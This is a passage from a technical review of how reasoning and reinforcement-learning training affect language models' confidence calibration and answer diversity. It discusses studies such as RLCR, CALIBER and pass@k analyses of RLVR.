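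A very small reasoning budget can still hurt results. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because they often couldn't finish reasoning within 256. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

### Judging how sure experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested a different skill, predicting experts' ratings. They gave models statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors rate their confidence in many findings as low, medium, high or very high, and asked the models to predict the hidden rating. They set a similar task with cancer-risk ratings from the International Agency for Research on Cancer.

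Increasing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget made it overestimate the experts' confidence more, with no lasting gain in accuracy. Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, matching 48.7% of the experts' confidence ratings on 300 climate statements. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model without reasoning training, matched 45.0%, and a gap that small could be due to chance. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 89.3%.

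Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than the amount of reasoning. This is plausible, but their result with search enabled is weak evidence for it. In its public reports, the IPCC prints each confidence rating in brackets directly after the statement, so a model with search could have looked up the answer instead of judging the evidence better.

The task also measures how well a model predicts experts' confidence, rather than calibration in the usual sense, which is how closely a model's confidence in its own answers matches their accuracy. A model that is highly confident an IPCC statement is true could correctly predict that experts have only medium confidence in it. The results therefore show only that longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at estimating how settled the science is.

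Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that a model commits to an early hypothesis and becomes surer of it with every step, so that calibration first improves and then deteriorates as reasoning gets longer. This claim goes further than their data allow. They tested four prompted lengths of reasoning on Llama-3.1-8B, using 47 trick questions. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, they have results only without reasoning.

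The 8-billion-parameter model had its lowest ECE, 0.015, with the longest reasoning, contrary to the prediction that calibration would worsen. But its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.245 in that condition, and since ECE can't be smaller than this gap, the two figures can't both be right for the same responses. Only 42% of responses were usable, and the authors acknowledge that uncertain answers may have been more likely to drop out. The hypothesis is worth testing, but the paper provides little evidence for it.

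### Long traces as a warning sign

Long traces often signal wrong answers, but that doesn't mean the length caused the mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% of them right, and writes 5,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 40% right. If doubling every trace raised accuracy to 92% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, the longer traces would still end in wrong answers more often, even though more reasoning helped on both kinds of question.

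Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces on science questions went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. Up to about 10,000 tokens, the ECE stayed roughly level, so confidence was falling more or less in step with accuracy. Beyond that, calibration got slightly worse for the smaller models.

*U-Space* (2026) reports that wrong answers had longer traces than right ones on all four of its benchmarks, with medians 1.33 to 4.79 times as long. The ranges overlapped heavily, so length is a poor guide to whether a single answer is right. When the researchers artificially lengthened traces without adding anything that should change the model's certainty, some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, depending on how they combined the values of individual tokens.

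Trace length can still be a useful signal, since it takes no extra work to measure. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that Devic and colleagues found that length separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 in reasoning models, but only 0.56 to 0.60 in base models. They attribute the difference to reasoning training.

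Althoubi disputes that explanation after testing Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, which keeps the weights the same. On multiple-choice questions, the figures resembled those of Devic and colleagues. But on open-ended mathematics problems, length was about equally informative in both modes. The highest AUROC in the study, 0.965, came from a model with no reasoning training. Althoubi concludes that answer format explains the difference better than training does.

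To remove differences in difficulty, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* compared 16 runs on each of 500 mathematics problems, using a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. It tested a popular score that averages the model's confidence over a moving window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. These are the AUROCs for separating right runs from wrong ones:

| Way of ranking the runs | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
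|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

The score did no better than chance once trace length was controlled for. Token confidence drifts slowly up and down and is more likely to reach a low point in a longer trace, so a long trace gets a low score even if the model is no less sure overall. The study tested only one very small model, and only on mathematics.

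Other scores may avoid the problem. *Know What You Know* (2026) found that, in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the text after the reasoning trace had higher entropy for wrong answers than for right ones, even when the answers were of similar length. Token probabilities after reasoning therefore remained informative in these models.

Shorter runs on the same problem were more often right, but this doesn't show that cutting a run short would help, because a run that takes a wrong turn may become long as the model tries to recover. Measuring the effect of length itself requires experiments that control it, and their results differ partly because they intervene at different points. A budget that is too small stops a model before it has finished. Yoon and colleagues instead added "Wait" to traces that were already complete, and calibration didn't reliably improve. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal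 and colleagues in which pushing a model past its natural stopping point made its answers more scattered and less accurate.

### Does the wording match the model's internal confidence?

Apart from calibration, researchers have asked whether the words in a reasoning trace match the model's internal uncertainty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had a language model rate how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. They compared this rating with three estimates of the reasoning model's internal confidence, based on its token probabilities, its activations, and how consistently it produced the same step when rerun from that point.

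A model can do well on this test while being wrong. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B got 6% of questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The wording of its traces had an average decisiveness of 0.68, and the three estimates of its internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73. Decisiveness and estimated confidence were therefore about equal on average, but both were far too high given the model's accuracy. The comparison with accuracy is loose because these scores cover every step of the reasoning, not just the final answer.

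The three estimates sometimes disagreed widely. For QwQ-32B on the same exam, they averaged 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82 on the same traces, so whether the model's wording counted as faithful depended on which estimate was used. Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions trained on reasoning traces, and found that this training alone did not bring wording and internal confidence closer together. This finding is compatible with the improvement reported in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, because that paper compared stated confidence with whether the answers were correct.

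### Why the studies disagree

Many of the conflicting results are answers to different questions:

| Study | What it compared | Task | Standard | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning models and counterparts | Trivia and exams | Right answer | Stated confidence | Better in 33 of 36 comparisons |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reasoning models and counterparts | Mathematics, science, logic and facts | Right answer, for attempted questions | Stated confidence | Better on reasoning tasks, worse on facts for smaller models |
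| Mei and colleagues | Budgets of two models | Five benchmarks | Right answer | Stated confidence | Better on GPQA, worse on SimpleQA |
| Zhao and colleagues | Budgets of 14 models | Facts | Right answer or "I don't know" | Errors and abstentions | More errors in several models |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Budgets of one model | Climate and cancer-risk claims | Experts' ratings | Predicted rating | Worse with larger budgets |
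| Hiremath and Hiremath | Prompted lengths in one small model | Trick questions | Right answer | Stated confidence | Unclear |
| Gani and colleagues | Models with and without reasoning training | Mathematics, science, law and puzzles | Internal confidence | Decisiveness of wording | No improvement from training alone |
| Welch and colleagues | Same model with and without reasoning | Images | Right answer | Answer-token probability | Usually worse |

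Calibration after reasoning seems to depend most on the task. Reasoning models tend to state high confidence whatever the question, so they look better calibrated where reasoning helps them find the answer, as in mathematics, and worse where it doesn't, as with obscure facts. The TriviaQA results are an important exception, because calibration improved there with almost no change in accuracy. Unless developers reward calibration directly in training, a low ECE on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of a model's calibration on a harder one.

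A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart even if longer reasoning makes its calibration worse, so comparing models doesn't show whether a larger reasoning budget helps. Using the same measure of confidence in both tests, Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were clearly better calibrated, but that forcing them to continue reasoning had no reliable benefit. The newest leading models in the budget studies are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Later models may know more or decline to answer more often, and either would change the results on factual questions.

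The choice of measure can reverse a result even for the same model weights. Althoubi found that a higher answer-token probability in Qwen3-8B was associated with right answers when thinking mode was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. Agreement between runs can also be misleading, because two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when the model reasoned, in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for Qwen3-8B.

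Better confidence scores may make little practical difference when people can run a model several times and take a vote on the answer. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by signals such as token probability, across eight models and five benchmarks. None was reliably more accurate than counting every vote equally, and the weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

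## How does training for reasoning change the distribution, and can it preserve uncertainty?

Unlike writing a reasoning trace, training for reasoning changes a model's weights, and therefore the probability of every trace it might write. Training that rewards only correct answers tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, and often leaves its stated confidence near certainty whether or not the answer is right. Developers can also reward accurate confidence, which works well on questions that have an answer key.

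Training can narrow the distribution of a model's reasoning traces by making some traces more likely and others less likely. A single trace is only a sample from that distribution, so it can't narrow it. A model that splits 60/40 between two answers over repeated runs might split 99/1 after training, while writing traces that look much the same.

### How RLVR reweights answers

The checker in RLVR usually gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. It then makes above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns almost nothing from that problem.

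Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, set it out, training then looks for the distribution π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}),$$

where y is a complete output, R(y) is its reward, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and β sets how much leaving that model costs. The best possible distribution is

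$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise the objective, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_old(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, the checker accepts only A, and β is 0.25. The factor for A is e⁴, or about 54.6, and the factor for B is 1. The new weights are 0.6 × 54.6 = 32.8 and 0.4, so A gets 98.8% and B gets 1.2%. The entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.09. With a stronger penalty, β = 1, the split would be 80/20. If the checker accepted only B and β were still 0.25, B would rise from 40% to 97%, so the reward can reverse the model's initial preference as well as strengthen it.

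The formula applies to whole outputs, including their traces. But since the reward depends only on the answer, summing the probabilities of the traces that lead to each answer gives the same formula for answers. At this ideal optimum, training changes how often the model reaches each answer but not the relative probabilities of the traces that lead to it.

The formula also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two right answers. If they start at 30% and 10%, with wrong answers making up the other 60%, they end at about 73% and 24%. But real training only rewards answers that the model produces. In a group of eight attempts, an answer with a probability of 10% doesn't appear 43% of the time. If the model never produces that answer during training, the answer gets no reward, and the same formula cuts its probability from 10% to 0.6%. Gai and colleagues prove that right outputs are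 more likely to gain probability if they were already common, and they argue that this is one reason RLVR makes outputs less varied.

Many developers leave out the penalty. Without it, nothing in the objective keeps the model near its starting distribution, and how much the answers narrow depends on details such as the length of training.

### Entropy loss during training

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tracked token entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, averaged over its responses. Entropy collapsed early in training, and models with lower entropy gave less varied responses.

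The added certainty was a poor indicator of correctness. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its right responses than to its wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. The overconfidence got worse when the researchers adjusted the objective to lower entropy, and milder when they adjusted it to raise entropy. This is stronger evidence that entropy and overconfidence are linked than a correlation across models would be.

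The collapse in entropy wasn't necessary for accuracy. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on competition problems kept improving and overtook that of the model whose entropy had collapsed.

Token entropy covers every word of a response, so it can fall without the final answers becoming more alike. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring the answers by tracking the share of runs in which a small model solved each of its training problems. GRPO pushed these shares towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL, an alternative training method, kept them spread out. Runs agree when the share is near 1, but they may not when it is near 0, because wrong answers can differ from one another.

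Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at where in a trace RLVR has its effect. Verma compared the probability of each token before and after training, using 2,048 tokens of mathematical working by Qwen3-14B. The half of the tokens where the starting model was least certain accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the least certain 5% accounted for half of it. Part of this is unavoidable, since a token with a probability of 0.999 has almost no room to rise. But the result fits the idea that a trace has a few forks where it could go either way, and that training mostly changes which way the model goes at those forks.

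### Does RLVR add abilities or concentrate existing ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If a model solves a problem in a share p of its runs, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

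and the overall score is the average over problems. A problem that a model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.01 but a pass@256 of 0.92. With one try the score measures reliability, and with hundreds of tries it measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) summarizes the best-known result, in which Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR mainly helps a model find solutions the starting model could already reach. They also found that RLVR can reduce the number of problems solved when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large.

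Verma found the same pattern on 30 mathematics problems. Training Qwen3-14B raised single-try accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but success within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems that the starting model had never solved. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but noted that other methods of prolonged training might still expand what a model can do.

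The fall from 0.667 to 0.633 is a difference of one problem, from 20 to 19, which could easily be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 64 runs on average will fail all of the next 64 more than a third of the time.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, provides a larger test, using three separate training runs of Qwen2.5-7B and 256 tries per problem. These are the percentages of problems solved, averaged over the three runs:

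| Tries | Omni-MATH: before RLVR | After | MATH-500: before RLVR | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 74.1 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 36.8 | 61.0 | 88.4 |
| 16 | 39.2 | 49.6 | 82.0 | 95.1 |
| 64 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
| 256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 96.2 | 97.2 |

On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, all three trained models scored 0.2 to 1.5 points below the starting model at 256 tries. A gain of 15 points with one try shrank to 3 points with 64 tries and then disappeared, which is a clearer sign of concentration than the small loss at 256. On the easier MATH-500, the trained models were ahead at every number of tries.

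Zhou argues that the losses come from problems the starting model rarely solves. The ideal formula would help on those too, raising the probability of a right answer from 0.1% to about 5% with β = 0.25. But at a 1% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, so the problem itself provides almost no signal. Updates from other problems change the same weights and make the model's answers less varied in general, which can eliminate the rare solution before training rewards it.

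Zhou's evidence for where the losses fall is less secure than the results in the table. The paper reports 654 lost problems among those the starting model rarely solved, but only 201 among all problems, so the two counts can't be on the same scale. A remedy based on the same idea still worked. When the starting model failed all eight attempts at a problem, Zhou dropped the usual reward and instead pulled the model being trained back towards the starting model. On Omni-MATH, accuracy rose to 29.0% with one try and 73.0% with 256, better than both the starting model and ordinary RLVR.

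Several studies of agents, which take many steps and often use tools, support the other side of the dispute. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents kept outperforming their starting models as the number of tries grew, under three training algorithms. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), success within 64 tries on one type of question rose from 0.78 to 0.81 late in training, even though average reward was no longer rising.

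*MAG* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks a web agent solved within six tries from 14.4% to 21.3%, compared with a version trained only to imitate examples. The trained agent solved 21 tasks that the imitator didn't, and the imitator solved 9 that the trained agent didn't. But the reinforcement learning included expert demonstrations, so the agent may have learned things it would never have found by itself. Six tries are also too few to show which tasks the imitator could occasionally solve.

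The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million runs, so it will almost never succeed within 64 tries. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the model completes the task in 1.2% of runs and has a 52% chance of succeeding within 64 tries. The ability looks new on a pass@64 test, even though training only concentrated probability on steps the model could already take. This could be why agents often seem to gain more, since their tasks have many steps.

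Pass@k can also stay the same when a model learns to solve some problems but forgets how to solve as many others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) therefore counts gains and losses separately. It calls problems that only the trained model solves "support expansion" and those that only the starting model solves "support shrinkage".

### Lower token entropy need not mean fewer solutions

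Yu and colleagues warn that token entropy lumps together several kinds of variety, including uncertainty in failed runs, different wordings of the same solution, and distinct solutions. In their experiments, failed runs generally had higher token entropy than successful ones. A model that turns failures into successes will therefore tend to lose entropy without losing any solutions.

In one study, researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with six versions of RLVR, then sorted the valid, correct solutions by mathematical strategy. They computed an effective number of strategies from the entropy over strategies. The trained models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of the starting model's effective number. For comparison, going from an even split between two strategies to an 80/20 split keeps about 82%.

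One method, GTPO, drove token entropy almost to zero early in training but kept 84–86% of the effective strategies. Every method lost some variety, and GTPO lost the most. It also had the lowest success rate within 64 tries on MATH-500, with the smaller model falling from 92.8% before training to 85.6%. Yu and colleagues trained with each method only once and had a language model judge whether the solutions were valid, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

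These strategies all lead to the same right answer. When a question is open, keeping several answers matters more than keeping several routes to one answer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary RLVR gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and gives "I don't know" the same zero as a confident mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

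$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model reports 0.7, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, so it earns 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49. If it reports 1.0, it pays nothing when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, so it earns 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. In general, for an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

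The second term is smallest when q = p, so the model earns the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms of the reward are needed. If developers rewarded calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. With RLCR, that strategy scores 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being right scores p² on average. This also depends on the type of penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.31 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would again score higher.

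RLCR preserves uncertainty in the model's stated confidence but not in the spread of its answers. Suppose A has a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. A model that always answers A and reports 0.6 confidence gets an average reward of 0.36. A model that answers A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, with honest confidence each time, gets 0.28. RLCR therefore rewards a model for settling on A while reporting that A may be wrong.

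Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence. They also trained the model separately on mathematics, and tested each version on other datasets:

| Training and test | Measure | Starting model | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
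| HotpotQA, same task | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same task | Accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| | ECE | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | Accuracy | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| | ECE | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's accuracy and calibration error add up to 1.00, so it must have reported almost 100% confidence on nearly every answer. Its confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.69 with almost no loss of accuracy.

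RLCR also asks the model to discuss its uncertainty before giving a numerical confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Giving the RLVR model the same instruction only cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the discussion, its ECE was still 0.09.

Out of domain, an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is a big improvement but still a large error. The model's confidence was also inconsistent across runs. When only one answer can be right, the confidence it gives to different answers in different runs should add up to no more than 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets, so the model was still overconfident in mutually exclusive answers. The RLVR model's totals were much further off.

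### Estimates before and after reasoning

RLCR scores each stated confidence against a single answer. CALIBER, by Finlay and colleagues, also trains the estimate the model gives before reasoning, so the model learns to predict from the question alone how often repeated runs would succeed. If the prediction is accurate, a user gets some of the information from one run that would otherwise require many runs.

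The early estimate was hard to train. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts in a group. Every attempt's early estimate had the same target, the group's success rate, so the rewards for it differed little. The early estimates collapsed to a few values. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training the early estimate alone before adding the other rewards.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several methods, including their own version of RLCR. These are the ECEs of the confidence stated after reasoning:

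| Test | Starting model | RLVR | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |

CALIBER's accuracy on mathematics was 78.0%, against 78.9% for RLVR. The mathematics results may make every trained model look slightly better than it is, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which checkpoint to report. They made no further selection for the other three tests.

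In a 30-billion-parameter model, RLCR almost matched CALIBER on mathematics (0.029 against CALIBER's 0.022) but did much worse on GPQA (0.130 against 0.025). Swapping the targets, so that the early estimate had to match a single answer's result and the late estimate had to match the group's success rate, made little difference to the smaller model on mathematics, but it worsened both models' calibration on all three other tests. On those tests, the smaller model's confidence rose by about 5 points during reasoning when its answer was right and fell by about 4 when it was wrong, so its late estimate did use the reasoning trace, but only a little.

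### The habit of reporting high confidence

A reward for honest confidence can only reinforce confidence levels that the model sometimes reports. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three reasoning models reported confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and that their confidence clustered at a few high values even when they were wrong.

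Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on a hard question but almost always reports a confidence of 0.9. Reporting 0.3 would raise its average reward under RLCR by 0.36. But if it reports 0.3 only once in a thousand runs, most groups of attempts won't include it, and training can't reinforce it. Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes on each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already reports it.

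RLCR training reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error but did not improve its AUROC. The trained model mostly switched between a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a right response gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.2. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses at each target value, learning confidence from all of them but reasoning only from the right ones.

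With this preparation, RLCR's average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight others. The preparation also improved calibration for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested, without lowering average accuracy.

### Training agreement, or asking for several answers

Another approach trains agreement between runs instead of stated confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CSR, which rewards right responses for agreeing with the rest of their group and wrong responses for disagreeing with it. This narrows the answer distribution where the model is right and widens it where the model is wrong, so entropy over repeated runs better predicts mistakes.

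For Llama-3.1-8B, the average ECE on four question-answering datasets was 0.173 before training, 0.186 after RLVR, 0.163 after RLCR and 0.108 after CSR. RLCR helped much less here than in Damani and colleagues' experiments, so its benefit seems to depend on the model and setup. With CSR, however, a user has to run the model several times to get a confidence estimate.

Multi-answer reinforcement learning trains a model to output a distribution of answers directly. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to consider several possibilities in one trace and finish with three different answers. The reward is the number of correct answers in the set. In a second version, the model also gives its confidence in each answer, and the reward is reduced by the average squared gap between confidence and correctness.

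The clearest benefit was on DDXPlus, a medical dataset whose answer key lists several plausible diagnoses for each patient. With the correctness reward alone, one response from the multi-answer model contained an average of 0.79 correct diagnoses and used 677 tokens, compared with 0.62 correct diagnoses and 1,191 tokens for three separate runs of a model trained to give a single answer. In 30 answers to the same question, the multi-answer model gave about eight different diagnoses, while the single-answer model gave about four.

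The first diagnosis on the list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for single-answer training. But on programming problems, the first answer's accuracy rose from 29% to 49%.

The version with confidence figures was very well calibrated on DDXPlus, with an ECE of 0.01 for the first answer. On HotpotQA it did worse than single-answer RLCR, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.13. Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's tendency to make its three figures add up to 1. The right answer was in the set less than 30% of the time, so the model should have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't listed. Training didn't remove this tendency, much as RLCR alone didn't stop the model from tending to report 0.9.

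### Does the narrowing carry over to questions without an answer key?

All of these methods require answers that can be scored. RLCR, CALIBER and CSR require each answer to be marked right or wrong. Multi-answer training can accept several right answers, but only because the answer key lists them. On a question with no key, c in the RLCR formula is undefined, and no reward can indicate whether 0.6 was the right confidence to report.

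Models trained on mathematics and code still answer questions on other subjects, and their overconfidence spreads to those answers. A 7-billion-parameter model that Finlay and colleagues trained on mathematics with RLVR had an accuracy of 38.6% and an ECE of 0.609 on GPQA's science questions. The two figures add up to 0.995, so the model must have claimed near-certainty on almost every question. Wang and colleagues found that RLVR on mathematics raised the average ECE on eight general benchmarks from 0.469 to 0.515. Improvements in calibration also spread, as the out-of-domain results for RLCR and CALIBER show.

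Jin and colleagues provide the closest evidence on the answer distribution. They measured the model's entropy on both prompts and responses, and found that training on mathematics lowered entropy on prompts from other domains, though less than on mathematics prompts. But they measured the entropy of token predictions, and their tests outside mathematics covered coding and instruction following, which software can check. A model could make more confident token predictions, and state higher confidence, while its answers to an open question still split 60/40 over repeated runs.

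The effects of training could therefore plausibly carry over to questions without an answer key, but these experiments don't establish that they do. That would depend on what the model learns at points where its reasoning could go several ways. If it learns which steps are sound in mathematics, it could still consider as many lines of argument about ethics as before. If it learns a general habit of committing early to one line of thought, its answers to open questions could narrow as well. The reward formula gives no reason to expect such narrowing to favour the better answer. Under that formula, a question on which every answer earns the same reward keeps its old distribution, so any change would be a side effect of updates made for other problems.

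## What happens when a question has several defensible answers?

A question can have several defensible answers because more than one solution is correct, or because people reasonably disagree. A model that settles on one answer misses the others, even if its answer is good. Longer reasoning helps models find more of the correct solutions to a puzzle, though they can still miss most of them. Training for reasoning seems to make models worse at predicting how people's opinions divide. Some evidence suggests that reasoning strengthens whatever view a model started with, but the result of the main test has another plausible explanation.

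### Puzzles with many correct solutions

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, gave models puzzles in which they had to find every correct solution. In one type, the solutions are all the subsets of a set of numbers that add up to a target. For example, the set {8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45, 48} has five subsets that add up to 62, including 14 + 48 and 8 + 16 + 38. In the other type, the solutions are all the timetables that avoid clashes between courses, rooms and teachers. A search program had already found all the solutions, so the researchers could calculate recall, the share of correct solutions that the model listed.

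After answering, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. If a model lists three of the five subsets and reports 95% confidence, its recall is 60%, so it is overconfident by 35 points. Guan and colleagues measured this gap with expected calibration error (ECE), using recall in place of accuracy. But they asked for confidence "in the proposed answer" without mentioning completeness, so some models may have rated only whether the solutions they listed were correct. With long reasoning, 86% of the subsets Qwen3-8B listed were correct, but it found only 21% of all the correct subsets.

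The researchers compared short reasoning, prompted by telling models to think step by step, with the long reasoning of models trained for it. Only the Qwen3-8B comparison used the same weights for both. With short reasoning, expected calibration error (ECE) was above 78% for every model family. Long reasoning improved recall and lowered confidence. It brought ECE below 10% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but ECE stayed above 56% for the open-weight models.

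Longer traces also tended to end with lower confidence, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning often made models more willing to guess at obscure facts. The difference may arise because searching longer for subsets turns up solutions the model had missed, which is a reason to suspect that there are more, while reasoning longer about a stranger's birthday produces no such evidence.

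Raising the temperature hardly changed recall, confidence or ECE. Guan and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature varies the wording without making the model search more widely. Another possible reason is that they calculated recall for each response separately. If a higher temperature makes responses list different solutions but no more of them, the recall of each response stays the same, even though the responses together cover more.

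Combining 32 runs of Qwen3-8B raised recall from 10% to 50% on timetables and from 21% to 51% on subsets, so the model could reach many solutions that a typical run missed. But if each run had found a random tenth of the timetables, 32 runs would have covered 97% of them, so the runs must have repeated many of the same solutions or all failed on some of the puzzles.

Asking models to recheck their answers in the same conversation helped much less. Models using long reasoning found new solutions amounting to between 0.5% and 3% of the full set, and models using short reasoning found at most 0.3%. One recheck takes far less compute than 32 runs, but these figures suggest that a model rarely searches beyond the approaches it has already written down.

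### When people read the same thing differently

Some questions have more than one defensible answer because they can reasonably be read in more than one way. "Some of the students passed" usually suggests that not all of them did, but it is literally true even if everyone passed. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that reasoning moved several models towards the literal reading. For Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that followed the usual reading of "some" fell by 39.7 percentage points.

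Part of that shift came from the answer format. When the researchers reworded the question so that "no" matched the usual reading, reasoning made Qwen3-8B choose that reading 22.7 points more often, up from near zero. The model seems to have favoured "yes" when it didn't reason. But a bias towards "yes" can't explain the whole effect, because reasoning still made the usual reading 34 points less common in a three-way choice without yes or no labels. Not every model moved in this direction. Where the effect occurs, reasoning shifts a model from one defensible answer to another, so an accuracy score would rise or fall depending on which reading the answer key followed.

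Researchers can ask many people the same question and compare the model's output with the distribution of their answers, rather than choosing one right answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* with five datasets: one of posts labelled for hate speech, three made by splitting the emotion labels on posts into separate tasks, and one of pairs of chatbot responses compared for helpfulness.

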